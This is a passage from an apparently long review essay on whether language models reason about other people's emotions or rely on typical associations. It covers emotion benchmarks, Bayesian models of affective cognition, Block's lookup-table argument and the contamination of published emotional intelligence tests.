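
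| Compared with the writer's labels | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the writer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the writer | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models did better than the people, though neither did well. Their advantage was entirely in recall, since they found more of the emotions that the writers had ticked, but the emotions they chose were right no more often than those chosen by people similar to the writers. Adding the writer's age, gender and race to the prompt barely helped.

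The posts that everyone did well on had explicit wording, such as "happy" for joy or "thank you" for gratitude. Other posts gave outsiders few clues. One writer introduced a pet dove with a smiley and labelled the post love, excitement and optimism. Many writers also chose "neutral" for posts that contained emotional language. As in the example of the relieved parents, a model that follows the words in those posts would agree with most readers but not with the writer.

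Li and colleagues kept some first-person labels that looked spurious to them, because nobody can verify what a writer felt. The instructions asked writers which emotions their posts expressed, so a writer who was upset but thought the post didn't show it could correctly answer "neutral".

EXPRESS, the Reddit dataset from the previous section, gets first-person labels without asking anyone, because each hidden word is the writer's own. Writers weren't limited to a short list of emotions. Their posts average 259 words, compared with about 13 in GoEmotions.

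To allow for near-synonyms, Shu and colleagues also used a lexicon that links each word to any of eight basic emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. GPT-4o's word matched the writer's on all ten associations 39% of the time, or 44% if the prompt included four similar posts with their answers. In most cases, then, the two words differed in at least one association, though sometimes in only one.

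The three best chat models, including GPT-4o, overused words such as "anxious", "frustrated" and "overwhelmed" where writers had chosen "restless", "disheartened" or "agitated". They also tended to use milder words, such as "angry" for "furious". One would expect these mistakes from a model that predicts the typical reaction. But the team had set the models to give their most probable answer every time. If a model correctly gave "anxious" a 30% probability and four other words 10% each, it would still write "anxious" every time. The overuse could therefore come from this setting as well as from a crude representation of how people feel.

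More text about the writer didn't help GPT-4o identify the missing word. On 1,000 posts, it found the exact word 34.8% of the time when given an excerpt and 34.6% when given the full post, which was about 1,000 words longer. Either the useful details were already close to the missing word, or the model made little use of the rest.

In the blind test where experts slightly preferred GPT-4o's word to the writer's, fit with other details in the post was more often a reason for choosing the writer's word, while being more specific or better matching the definition of an emotion was more often a reason for choosing the model's. This is weak evidence, because all three experts made the same choice in only 36% of cases, but it raises the same worry, that the model may be better at applying the usual meaning of an emotion word than at identifying what this writer was feeling.

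### How varied a model's idea of an emotion is

If a model relies on typical reactions, it should represent guilt in much the same way whatever the person feels guilty about. CoRE (Cognitive Representations of Emotions) measures this. Bhattacharyya and colleagues first posted the study in August 2025 and had revised it heavily by October 2026, when its title was *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025).

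The benchmark has 270 everyday scenarios, each meant to evoke one of 15 emotions. The team started from situations that people had reported in a 1985 psychology study, had GPT-4o write more, and then checked and edited them by hand. Each prompt asks the reader to imagine having recently been in the situation and names the emotion, such as guilt, after the words "and you felt". The reader then rates 17 appraisals on an 11-point scale, such as how pleasant the situation was, how fair its cause was, and how responsible they felt.

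The team recruited 72 people in the United States and gave each of them 30 scenarios. It kept the data from 41 people after removing incomplete or careless responses, which left about 3.7 ratings per question, and averaged those ratings. Eight models released between late 2024 and 2026 answered the same questions.

Each scenario's 17 ratings serve as the coordinates of a point, so the scenarios for one emotion form a cloud of points. The Wasserstein-2 distance between two clouds of equal size is found by pairing each point in one with a point in the other so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible, then taking the square root of that average. If scenarios were rated on only one appraisal, guilt ratings of 2 and 4 and pride ratings of 8 and 10 would be paired as 2 with 8 and 4 with 10, for a distance of 6.

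The between-emotion distance is the average over all 105 pairs of emotions. For the within-emotion distance, the team randomly split each emotion's scenarios into halves, measured the distance between the halves, and averaged over many splits. A small within-emotion distance means that the person or model rates different scenarios for the same emotion, such as guilt, similarly. The separation ratio is the between-emotion distance divided by the within-emotion distance.

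Bhattacharyya and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the emotion from the 17 ratings. Its macro-F1 was 0.26 on people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models' ratings, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. This means that people's ratings of a guilt scenario often look like their ratings of a shame scenario, while the models' ratings differ more clearly. The scores measure the classifier's performance, so they don't show that people are bad at recognising emotions.

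| | Between | Within | Separation ratio | Ratio with added noise | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | | 0.26 | |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 1.51 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 1.66 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

People's ratings may be noisier than the models'. In a pilot, participants took a median of an hour per session, or about seven seconds per rating. Random error makes scenarios for the same emotion look less alike and different emotions harder to tell apart. The team therefore added random noise to the models' ratings, basing the amount on how much people disagreed about each question and how many had answered it.

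Averaged over the eight models, the separation ratio fell from 2.24 to 1.67, so noise of that size removes about 60% of the gap between models and people. The classifier result was less affected, with 73% of the average gap remaining. The team also estimated that the human ratio would be 1.39 with an unlimited number of raters, still well below the lowest model's 1.90. The size of the difference therefore depends a lot on how one corrects for noise, but the models are more uniform than people with either correction.

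The prompt also names the emotion, so a model that reads "you felt guilt" could fill in a standard set of ratings for guilt and ignore the scenario. When the team removed the name, the models' ratings became less uniform, but the separation ratios were still between 1.47 and 2.01, compared with about 1.31 for people. These figures are not directly comparable, because the people had seen the name.

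Without the name, the models also often described feeling an emotion other than the intended one. A separate model judged that their descriptions matched the intended emotion only 53% of the time on average. No model described contempt in any of the contempt scenarios. Even in the scenarios where a model described the intended emotion, its ratio was higher than people's.

Six versions of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, give some idea of when this uniformity arises. Its ratings within an emotion already varied less than people's during pretraining, when the model learns to predict ordinary text. Its ratings of different emotions became much more distinct from one another after a middle stage of training on reasoning-heavy data. The later stages, which turn the model into a chatbot, changed little, so chatbot training is an unlikely cause, at least in this one small model.

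Uniform ratings are expected from a model that relies on typical associations, but they could also come from consistent use of a theory. Appraisal theories connect guilt with feeling responsible. Someone who applied such a theory strictly would infer from "you felt guilt" that the person felt responsible, whatever they had done. Inferring a mental state from an emotion in this way counts as emotion reasoning, and it would produce similar ratings for every guilt scenario.

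Another result in *Too Categorical to be Human* fits this explanation at least as well. The team asked models and people which appraisals distinguish pairs of emotions, and compared their answers with the appraisals that separated those emotions in the ratings. The average correlation was between 0.24 and 0.55 for the models, but only 0.06 for people. The models were therefore fairly consistent about what distinguishes emotions, although relying on stock descriptions could also make them consistent.

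Appraisals that the emotion does not determine would be more informative. For example, one person feels guilty about a broken promise that would take weeks to put right, and another about a broken promise to someone who has since died. Both may feel equally responsible, but only the first has much work to do. A model that gave both the same rating for effort would be ignoring the scenario, and no theory of guilt would justify the equal ratings.

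CoRE also provides little information about differences between individuals, because it averages people's ratings for each scenario and examines how an emotion varies across situations. Giving models a nationality, such as Japanese or Nigerian, produced no detectable change in their ratings. Personality descriptions did change the ratings, usually moving them further from the human averages. But a model told to be disagreeable probably ought to differ from the average American participant, so the larger difference doesn't show that the model was wrong.

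### Disagreement as part of the answer

Öhman and Koufakou note that many researchers think disagreement among raters is often legitimate and that a model should predict it. CoRE's human data supports this view. Participants who differed from the other raters in a particular way on half of the scenarios tended to differ in the same way on the other half, with a correlation of 0.66, which random error wouldn't produce. The noise that the team added to the models' ratings therefore partly allowed for real differences between people, which makes it a strict control.

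*SHALA-LLM* (2026) treats the GoEmotions key as a distribution over labels. Of the 6,567 comments it counts, only 22% have a single label, and 24% have four or more. Demszky and colleagues reported a single label for 83% of comments. The difference probably comes mostly from whether labels chosen by only one annotator are kept.

Asking a model to predict the distribution of annotators' labels changes what counts as a good answer. Suppose three of five annotators choose remorse for a comment and two choose embarrassment. Under majority scoring, "remorse" is right. If the key is instead 60% remorse and 40% embarrassment, a model that gives remorse 100% is 40 percentage points too high. A one-word reply doesn't give percentages, so the tester has to ask for them or collect many answers to the same question.

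Five annotators are too few to estimate such percentages well. If 60% of all possible annotators would choose remorse, the share in a random group of five has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Even a perfect model would often seem wrong on individual comments, so only an average over many comments would be informative.

A distribution of readers' answers also can't be read as the probability that the writer felt each emotion. If every reader thinks the parents are sad, the answer key is 100% sadness, even though 30 of the 100 parents are relieved. First-person labels from all the parents would give the correct 70–30 distribution, but a model could learn those percentages as an association too. Its answer would then match how often parents in general are relieved, but it would be the same for every parent.

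## What reasoning about another person's emotions would be, and whether a test could show it

A reader needs to know something about each parent to tell the 30 relieved ones from the 70 sad ones, such as whether they had been longing for a quiet house. Reasoning about emotions uses facts like this about a person's goals, beliefs and expectations. Psychologists have described the process precisely enough to calculate its results, so we can say where a program that reasons would give different answers from one that only links events to feelings.

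Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, assume that everyone has a lay theory of emotion, which is everyday knowledge about the causes and effects of feelings. In their model, an outcome combines with a person's goals to cause an emotion, and the emotion causes words, expressions and actions. Observers can reason forward, from a missed bus to annoyance, or backward, from a stranger frowning at a bus stop to the guess that the stranger has missed the bus.

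Nobody could store the emotional effect of every possible event, so Ong and colleagues suggest that observers reduce events to a few features that matter for emotion. Spilling coffee, missing a bus and falling off a bicycle have little in common on the surface, but each is an unexpected loss. The features also depend on the person. Winning $100 is exciting for someone who expected $50 and disappointing for someone who expected $200.

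### The rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a job and is unsuccessful. Among such applicants, 70% wanted the job. Those who wanted it are sad with probability 0.8, and those who didn't are sad with probability 0.1. If we know only about the rejection, the probability that she is sad is:

P(sad | rejected) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

A program that has only learned how often sadness follows rejection also gives a 0.59 probability that the rejected applicant is sad, so her case doesn't distinguish it from a reasoner. The two would give different answers if they were also told that she didn't want the job. The reasoner would stop averaging over applicants who wanted the job and those who didn't, and would answer 0.1. The program would stay at 0.59 and still label her "sad".

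The backward inference uses the same numbers. Of 1,000 rejected applicants, 700 wanted the job and 560 of them are sad, while 300 didn't want it and 30 of them are sad. If we see that an applicant is sad after a rejection, she is one of 590 people, of whom 560 wanted the job. Bayes' rule expresses this as:

P(wanted | sad, rejected) = (0.7 × 0.8) / 0.59 ≈ 0.95

Her sadness therefore raises the probability that she wanted the job from 0.7 to about 0.95. If she isn't sad, the probability falls to 140 in 410, or about 0.34.

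Beliefs enter in the same way. If the rejection letter is still in the post and she thinks she got the job, her feelings depend on the outcome she believes in. In general, a reasoner considers each combination of goals and beliefs the person might have, works out what she would feel in each case, and weights the answers by how likely each combination is:

P(emotion | situation) = Σ P(emotion | situation, goals, beliefs) × P(goals, beliefs | situation)

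A person's situation includes what they have done, and actions are evidence of goals. If the applicant spent three weeks preparing for the interview, she probably wanted the job, even if nobody says so.

### How well the model describes people

Ong and colleagues tested their account on a simple gambling game. A hundred people watched stick figures spin wheels with three cash prizes and rated the figures' feelings on eight emotions. The team considered seven features of each spin and kept three: the amount won, how far it was above or below the wheel's average prize, and the size of that difference regardless of direction. Including the size allowed a disappointing result to count for more than an equally large pleasant surprise.

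In a second experiment, a grey square hid the result. Another 122 people saw how the figure felt and judged how likely each prize was. The team predicted these judgements by applying Bayes' rule to the ratings from the first experiment, with one adjustable number for noise. The predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.81. Judgements from one half of the participants correlated at 0.90 with those from the other half, so the predictions could not have been much closer.

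The same approach covers surface cues. In a third experiment, people saw the prize, the figure's face, or both. A model that combined the two by Bayes' rule had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings when they saw both, compared with 0.73 for the face alone and 0.69 for the prize alone. A reasoner can likewise treat the sarcastic "I'm thrilled" about a lost suitcase as evidence to weigh against the situation.

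People's reactions to a wheel of fortune reveal little about emotions in friendship or work. *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features* (Skerry and Saxe, 2015) used 200 short stories, each meant to convey one of 20 emotions. In one, a company announces huge payroll cuts, and the next day Naomi's boss asks her to come into his office and close the door. People chose the intended emotion 65% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. A simple classifier chose it 57% of the time using people's ratings of 38 appraisals, such as whether someone had caused the situation on purpose. The classifier was less accurate when it used ratings of six basic emotions, or of how pleasant and how intense the feeling was.

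But the classifier was never given the stories. People had already done the hard part by working out from the text that, for example, Naomi had no control over the cuts. Skerry and Saxe also scanned the brains of 22 people as they read. In regions involved in thinking about other minds, the similarity of two emotions' appraisals predicted the similarity of their brain patterns better than the similarity of the words in their stories did. The relationship was modest, and word counts are a crude comparison by present standards, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that people rely on subtler verbal associations.

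Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, built a program that predicts the emotions of players on the game show *Golden Balls*. In the game, two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it, and if both steal, they get nothing. If only one steals, that player takes everything. The program first infers from a player's choice what the player probably wanted and expected, including whether they cared about fairness and about how they would look to the audience. It then computes appraisals, such as how far the result fell short of the player's expectations, and uses these to predict 20 emotions.

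The team compared the program with 1,512 people who predicted the feelings of 20 invented players, each with a photo and a short description. The program scored 0.85 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. A second version used average goals and beliefs instead of inferring them from the player's choice. It scored 0.76, which looks almost as good.

The two versions differed much more on individual players. People expected a software engineer who had split the pot and lost everything to be more envious than a city councillor in the same position, because they thought the engineer cared more about being taken advantage of. The team collected ratings of what each player wanted and expected, and examined how well each version predicted such departures from the typical player. Agreement was 0.44 for the full program and 0.09 for the version without the inference. A program can therefore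 predict quite well what people in general will feel while missing nearly everything that distinguishes one person from another, and a benchmark that averages over many typical situations would hardly show the difference.

Both figures measure agreement with observers. Nobody asked real players how they felt, and Houlihan and colleagues say they were modelling how people think about emotions, whether or not that thinking is correct.

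### Neighbouring abilities

People who reason about emotions can be systematically wrong. Saxe and Houlihan (2017), in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind*, note that observers tend to assume others share their desires and values, and underestimate how well people recover from major events. Someone who predicts that a rejected applicant will still be miserable a year later may be reasoning from a mistaken theory, so a wrong answer on a test doesn't rule out reasoning.

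Reasoning about emotions also does not require having them. Houlihan and colleagues' program predicts that the engineer will be envious, but nobody would conclude that the program feels envy.

Empathy usually means sharing another person's feelings or caring about them, which is different from judging accurately what they feel. A swindler has to judge accurately what his victims hope for and fear, but he doesn't need to care about them. A kind friend may be moved by someone's tears and still misjudge the reason for them. Psychologists sometimes use "cognitive empathy" for working out what another person feels, which is close to emotion reasoning, so a claim that a model has or lacks empathy is hard to assess unless the person making it says which meaning they intend.

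The Sally–Anne task requires an inference from a belief to an action. A child could pass it by predicting where Sally will look for her marble without knowing how she will feel when it isn't there. Much emotion reasoning also involves no false belief. Saxe and Houlihan describe research in which 10-month-old infants seemed surprised when a figure reached its goal and then cried, whereas children usually don't pass the standard Sally–Anne task until around four. A model's score on false-belief questions is therefore a poor substitute for a test of emotion reasoning, although some situations require both abilities, such as that of the student who wrongly believes he has passed his exam.

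Explaining a judgement is a separate skill from making it. According to Saxe and Houlihan, people mostly can't state their intuitive theories or observe themselves using them. Someone may see at once that a colleague is putting on a brave face but struggle to say how they can tell. Someone who has read many advice columns can also write a plausible paragraph about why rejection hurts, however they reached their answer. Researchers therefore have to investigate separately whether a language model's written reasons reflect how it reached its answer.

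### Four behavioural signs

If a model reasons through goals and beliefs, its answers should follow a certain pattern when the story or the question changes. The following probabilities for the applicant's case refer to sadness, except in the last row.

| What the reader learns | Fixed link from rejection to sadness | Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| She was rejected | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| She was rejected and had wanted the job | 0.59 | 0.80 |
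| She was rejected and had not wanted the job | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| She was rejected and the interview was on a Tuesday | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| She was rejected and is sad: did she want the job? | no answer | 0.95 |

A model that reasons about emotions changes its answer when the relevant facts change, and by a sensible amount. A model whose sadness score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 on reading that the applicant didn't want the job would have reacted to the sentence, but it would still call her sad. Even a large change in the right direction could come from pattern matching. If stories that contain "didn't want" and a loss usually end in relief, a model could learn to link that combination with relief, using "didn't want" only as a surface cue.

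Adding an irrelevant fact shouldn't change a model's answer. Without this condition, a model that changed its answer whenever anyone added a sentence would seem sensitive to goals. But it can be hard to decide which facts are irrelevant. Ong and colleagues cite the finding that people expect someone who missed a flight by five minutes to feel worse than someone who missed it by half an hour. In their gambling game, however, a near miss on the wheel didn't help predict how people thought the players felt. A test writer who assumed that near misses always matter, or never do, would mark some reasonable answers wrong, so it is safer to ask people which changes make a difference.

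Reasoning should also work backward, from an emotion to its cause. In another of Ong and colleagues' examples, you find a friend crying uncontrollably. Failing an exam would make her sad, but you remember that she is no longer taking classes, so you look for another cause. A program that relied only on a strong link between crying students and failed exams would attribute her crying to an exam. Backward inference can also identify a person's beliefs and goals together. Saxe and Houlihan describe an experiment that used a story about Grace, who puts white powder in another girl's coffee. The powder is poison, and the girl dies. When people saw Grace smiling afterwards, they inferred that she had known what the powder was and had wanted the girl to die.

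*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) uses such reversals as a test. In its example, Amy wants to go to the local state college, but her parents prefer a private one. A friend who knows this and sees that she is disappointed can infer that the state college rejected her. Another friend, who knows which college accepted her but not which she preferred, can infer her preference from her disappointment. Each item is built from an outcome, two appraisals and an emotion, and the test-taker must infer whichever one is left out.

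A reasoner's inferences from desires to emotions must also be consistent with its inferences from emotions to desires. Suppose it gives a 0.7 probability that the applicant wanted the job, and a probability of sadness of 0.8 if they did and 0.1 if they didn't. It should then give a probability of about 0.95 that a sad applicant wanted the job, and an answer of 0.5 would be inconsistent. But this consistency is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because a program could achieve it by counting, without any theory of why people are sad. Frequencies obey Bayes' rule, so a program that counted wanted jobs and sad applicants in 1,000 stories with these proportions would also find that 560 of the 590 sad applicants had wanted the job.

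For that reason, it is important whether the ability carries over to unfamiliar combinations, where there are no past examples to count. Suppose a man enters a marrow in the village show and hopes to come second, because the winner has to organise next year's show. He wins. Few stories link first prize with dismay, but a reader who takes his goal into account can easily infer it. In Saxe and Houlihan's example, a friend who is up at five is more likely to feel smug if she chose to get up and used the time well than if a screaming baby woke her.

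The number of possible cases doubles with each yes-or-no fact about a person and a situation, so 20 facts give 2^20, or just over a million. A program that had to see every case would need a million examples, while one that combined the facts by working out what the person wanted and expected might need a few dozen.

It is hard to show that a plot is unfamiliar to a large language model, because outsiders usually can't search its training data. A plot that its writer thinks is original may have appeared in many short stories. Even if it hasn't, the village show follows a familiar pattern, in which a prize turns out to be a burden, and a model could have learned that pattern. A test can also ask how someone would have felt if things had gone differently. People can easily answer such questions, but psychologists had hardly modelled them when Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018) reviewed the field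 in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*. If the man is dismayed at winning, he would presumably have been pleased with second place. Asking about both outcomes makes it harder for a model to succeed with a single stock reaction.

### Whether reasoning and pattern matching exclude each other

The complaint about emotion benchmarks treats reasoning and pattern matching as alternatives, which is itself controversial. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) argue that the wider debate over whether these models have human-like capacities or match shallow patterns stems from deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

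One position is that association and inference differ in kind. An association records that two things tend to occur together, whereas a reasoner represents what causes what. Suppose the rejected applicant is sad, but her dog died the same morning, and such a death makes people sad with probability 0.95 whether or not they wanted a job. Her sadness is then no longer evidence that she wanted the job, and the probability that she did falls from 0.95 back to 0.7. A learned link between sadness after a rejection and having wanted the job would leave it at 0.95. Adding an association for applicants whose dogs have died would fix this case, but illness, divorce and bad news from home would need others. A causal model handles all of these because it represents that another cause can explain the sadness.

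Houlihan and colleagues similarly argue that a program could learn direct links from the choices and prizes in their game show to emotions, but it wouldn't explain why those features matter to the players. They concluded in 2023 that language models had not yet approached the causal reasoning that humans develop by childhood. That conclusion is about the models of the time and doesn't follow from the distinction itself.

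Others see a scale that runs from a lookup table to a general model of people. A lookup table covers only the exact questions stored in it. A link between rejection and sadness covers every text about rejection, and a link between losing something one wanted and sadness also covers missed buses, lost suitcases and failed marriages. A program that can infer what people wanted from what they did covers still more. On this view, asking whether a model reasons is like asking whether someone is tall, because the answer may be obvious at the extremes but there is no exact point at which it changes.

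Two psychological models, both standard examples of how reasoning about emotions might work, contain learned associations. Ong and colleagues predict emotions with a weighted sum of three features, and they chose the weights to match people's ratings. Houlihan and colleagues' program learned from observers' judgements which appraisals go with envy and which with relief. These associations differ from a link between rejection and sadness mainly in that they begin with what an event means to the person.

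That seems to me a good reason to doubt that pattern matching and reasoning exclude each other. People who think the two differ in kind can accept it, though, and say that reasoning is made of associations but counts as reasoning because of how they fit together. This disagreement matters less for designing a test than it first appears, because both sides would want to know how widely a model's answers remain correct as goals, beliefs and causes vary, and neither would be impressed by success on typical cases.

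A different objection is that the standard is unfair, because people also rely on scripts. When a friend's mother dies, we say how sorry we are without first estimating what the friend wanted. Saxe and Houlihan describe people's intuitive theory of mind as biased and full of simplifying heuristics. If a person who follows a script counts as understanding emotions, it is odd to say that a model doesn't because it answers the same way.

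Yeo and Jaidka draw on dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, automatic "System 1" thinking from slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking. They suggest that reasoning about emotions probably requires a shift to System 2. The models they tested seemed to them to be mostly using System 1, partly because of responses like Gemma's to any mention of unfairness. Ignoring the rest of a story is a real fault, but speed is a poor way to detect it. A slow, deliberate answer can consist entirely of stock phrases, and an observer may see immediately that someone who split the pot and lost it feels betrayed while still relying on what that player wanted and expected.

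The fairness objection succeeds against tests that compare models with an ideal reasoner. In Skerry and Saxe's experiment, people chose the intended emotion for only 65% of the stories, so a model that did the same would be hard to fault. The objection is less persuasive as a defence of shortcuts. People use scripts, but most can abandon one when they learn, for instance, that the friend had been estranged from a cruel mother for 30 years. A fair test would give people and models the same altered stories and measure how often each group still follows the script.

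Finally, one can argue that "genuine" reasoning adds nothing to reliable performance. We credit other people with understanding without inspecting the mechanism in their heads. Ong and colleagues' approach describes only what conclusions an observer should draw, not how the brain draws them. If a model answered every question about people's feelings as well as a perceptive friend, someone who wanted advice would lose nothing if the model lacked some further, undetectable quality.

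This argument relies heavily on the words "every question". A tester can ask only a few thousand questions, but users will ask others. How a model produces its answers therefore matters even to someone who cares only about performance, because it affects which untested questions the model will get right. The harder case is one where performance would be the same on all questions.

### A machine that stores every answer

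The philosopher Ned Block constructed such a case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, a view he developed from Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by their conversation.

1. An hour of typed conversation can contain only so many words, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite.
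2. A large team with unlimited time could in principle write down all the conversations in which one party's contributions are sensible.
3. A simple machine could search this list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and type out its next line.
4. For an hour, the machine could respond sensibly to anything.
5. It would nonetheless have no intelligence, because people had thought of every reply beforehand.
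6. The capacity to respond sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how the responses come about.

The machine would show all four signs of emotion reasoning because its list would include a conversation in which the applicant wanted the job, another in which she didn't, one that mentions Tuesday, and one about the man with the marrow. If Block is right, no set of answers, however varied, logically guarantees that reasoning produced them.

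The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and he supports this with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He appears brilliant in both games, but once we know his method, we stop treating his moves as evidence of his own ability. The machine's stored replies also came from someone else, so they aren't evidence of its own intelligence.

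Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without working like a human brain. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible answers doesn't count as intelligence. He suggests that the missing element may have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more. His argument therefore offers no criterion for judging a system that falls between the Martians and the machine he rules out.

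Block argues that the machine is a valid counterexample even if nobody could build it, because a definition of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable case. The obstacle to building it is the number of possible conversations. Using a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, Block calculates that an hour's conversation of 100 sentences could go in 10^1500 ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

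In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated the physical limits on how much information can be stored and transmitted in space and time. According to the summary in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a machine that relied on memorised conversations could keep up the pretence of intelligence for a few seconds at most. Block and Shieber can both be right, because good answers may be excellent evidence that a machine is doing something other than looking them up, even if intelligence does not consist of giving good answers.

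Block estimates that there are 10^30 possible stories of two 20-word sentences. A language model with a trillion (10^12) parameters could store separate answers for only a tiny fraction of them. If it does well on a large random sample of new stories, it must be using something that applies to many stories.

A model that answers new items correctly could be relying on a broad learned association. "People are sad when they lose things" takes up very little space and gives the right answer for millions of unwritten stories. A model's limited size and its success on new items therefore rule out a lookup table, but they don't establish that the model considers anyone's goals. If the model also succeeds on stories where the broad association gives the wrong answer, it may be using a narrower one, so each success reduces the number of plausible alternatives to reasoning without eliminating them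 all.

Block observed that most people in a long conversation get bored, misread things and respond by free association, so a machine that only had to do as well as them could use fewer stored conversations and a "bag of tricks". He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program had no representation of the father's fear or of how the speaker felt about it.

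*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sceptics who see today's models similarly. They accept that the models are more flexible than a table, but think they rely on word statistics or a large collection of shallow heuristics. The paper presents evidence against this view from inside the models. This evidence is directly relevant to Block's point because it concerns how a model produces its answers.

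A published test is much easier to pass by memorizing answers. A model would need to store only 200 answers to do well on 200 published questions, rather than a list of 10^1500 conversations. If it had seen those answers in training, it could get every question right without using its general knowledge of what makes people sad, let alone reasoning about what a particular person wanted.

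## Published emotional intelligence tests and memorised answers

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions, with tests written for people. A typical question describes a situation in a few sentences and asks what someone in it feels or should do. Answering such a question is closer to reasoning about emotions than labelling a Reddit comment is. Language models do very well on these tests, but several of the tests are available online and may have been in the models' training data.

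### Other routes to the right answer

In one question from the 2008 Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU), an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace. The options are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. A model could choose relief by inferring that Alfonso disliked working for the supervisor and is glad it's over, or it could choose relief without reasoning about Alfonso's feelings.

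A language model may answer a question on a published emotional intelligence test correctly because it has memorised the question. The presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data is called contamination. However, *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites earlier work in which models had memorised test items but did not always use them when answering, so evidence of contamination is not enough to show that a score is inflated.

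A model can also have learned how a test works. Each item in the Regulation part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) describes a setback at work and lists four thoughts, and the test-taker picks two. Two of the four are always helpful, such as accepting what happened, and the other two are always harmful, such as blaming oneself. Anyone who has noticed this pattern can do well without reading about the setback.

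Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such familiarity can help, though not on emotion tests. They trained the small model Olmo 3 on half the questions in a benchmark of reasoning problems set in stories, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on those questions and on the half Olmo 3 hadn't seen. The gain on the unseen half can't come from remembered answers, so Olmo 3 had learned something about that kind of problem. Training on reworded versions of the questions had a similar effect. Accuracy didn't improve on a separate set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those, so they may have been too hard to reveal any progress.

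Finally, a model may have learned a general association between the end of something unpleasant and relief. This association gives the right answer to the question about Alfonso and to any new question in which the typical reaction is correct.

### How researchers look for contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large text collections, splits a question into overlapping 50-character strings and counts how many occur in the data. It classifies a question as clean if fewer than 20% of its strings occur, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between. For question-and-answer tests it checks only the questions, so a "dirty" question may appear in the data without its answer.

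Outsiders can rarely use this method because most companies don't publish their training data. It also misses rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues searched part of Olmo 3's training data for equivalents of the problems in two programming benchmarks. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in the first benchmark and for 76% of the problems in the second. None of the standard overlap filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

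Researchers without access to a model's training data can check for memorisation by asking the model to complete test items. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) points out that a model can usually reproduce a text word for word only if it saw the text many times, so a failure is weak evidence that the item was missing from the training data. A correct completion is ambiguous too, because some missing words are easy to guess.

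Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, hid the most informative word in each item of four well-known questionnaires on personality, values and morality. The 21 models tested supplied the hidden word 39% of the time on average, but GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. The weakest models, which the team used as a rough baseline for guessing, scored between 16% and 41% depending on the questionnaire. GPT-5 is unlikely to have done so well without training on the items. This makes it more plausible that models have also been trained on emotional intelligence tests, although none of the four questionnaires is one.

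The models almost always identified which trait an item was about, which Han and colleagues also count as memorisation. This measure is less convincing, because someone who had never seen the questionnaire could tell that an item about being reserved concerns extraversion.

One statistical method checks whether a model has read a test by comparing the probability it assigns to the questions in their original order and in a shuffled order. A model that has read the test as published may assign a higher probability to the original order. Braun considers this the most statistically careful approach that doesn't need the training data, but it misses tests that the model read in a different format or one question at a time.

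Researchers can also test for memorisation by writing new questions and comparing a model's scores on the old and new sets. For GSM8K, a widely used set of maths problems, researchers commissioned a new set that matched it on the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of people who solved each problem. A model that does much worse on the new problems has probably memorised some of the old ones. However, if the new problems are easier, they can hide memorisation. The comparison also cannot detect familiarity with the format, which helps equally with both sets.

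### Six models and five tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took five tests, ten times each, in December 2024 and January 2025.

The STEU has 42 questions. Most ask what someone feels, but six give the emotion and ask what probably caused it. GEMOK-Blends has 20 longer stories, with details such as a racing heart, and asks which two emotions the person felt. The Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) asks what an upset person should do. The two GECo subtests ask what the test-taker would think after a setback and how they would deal with an upset colleague or client.

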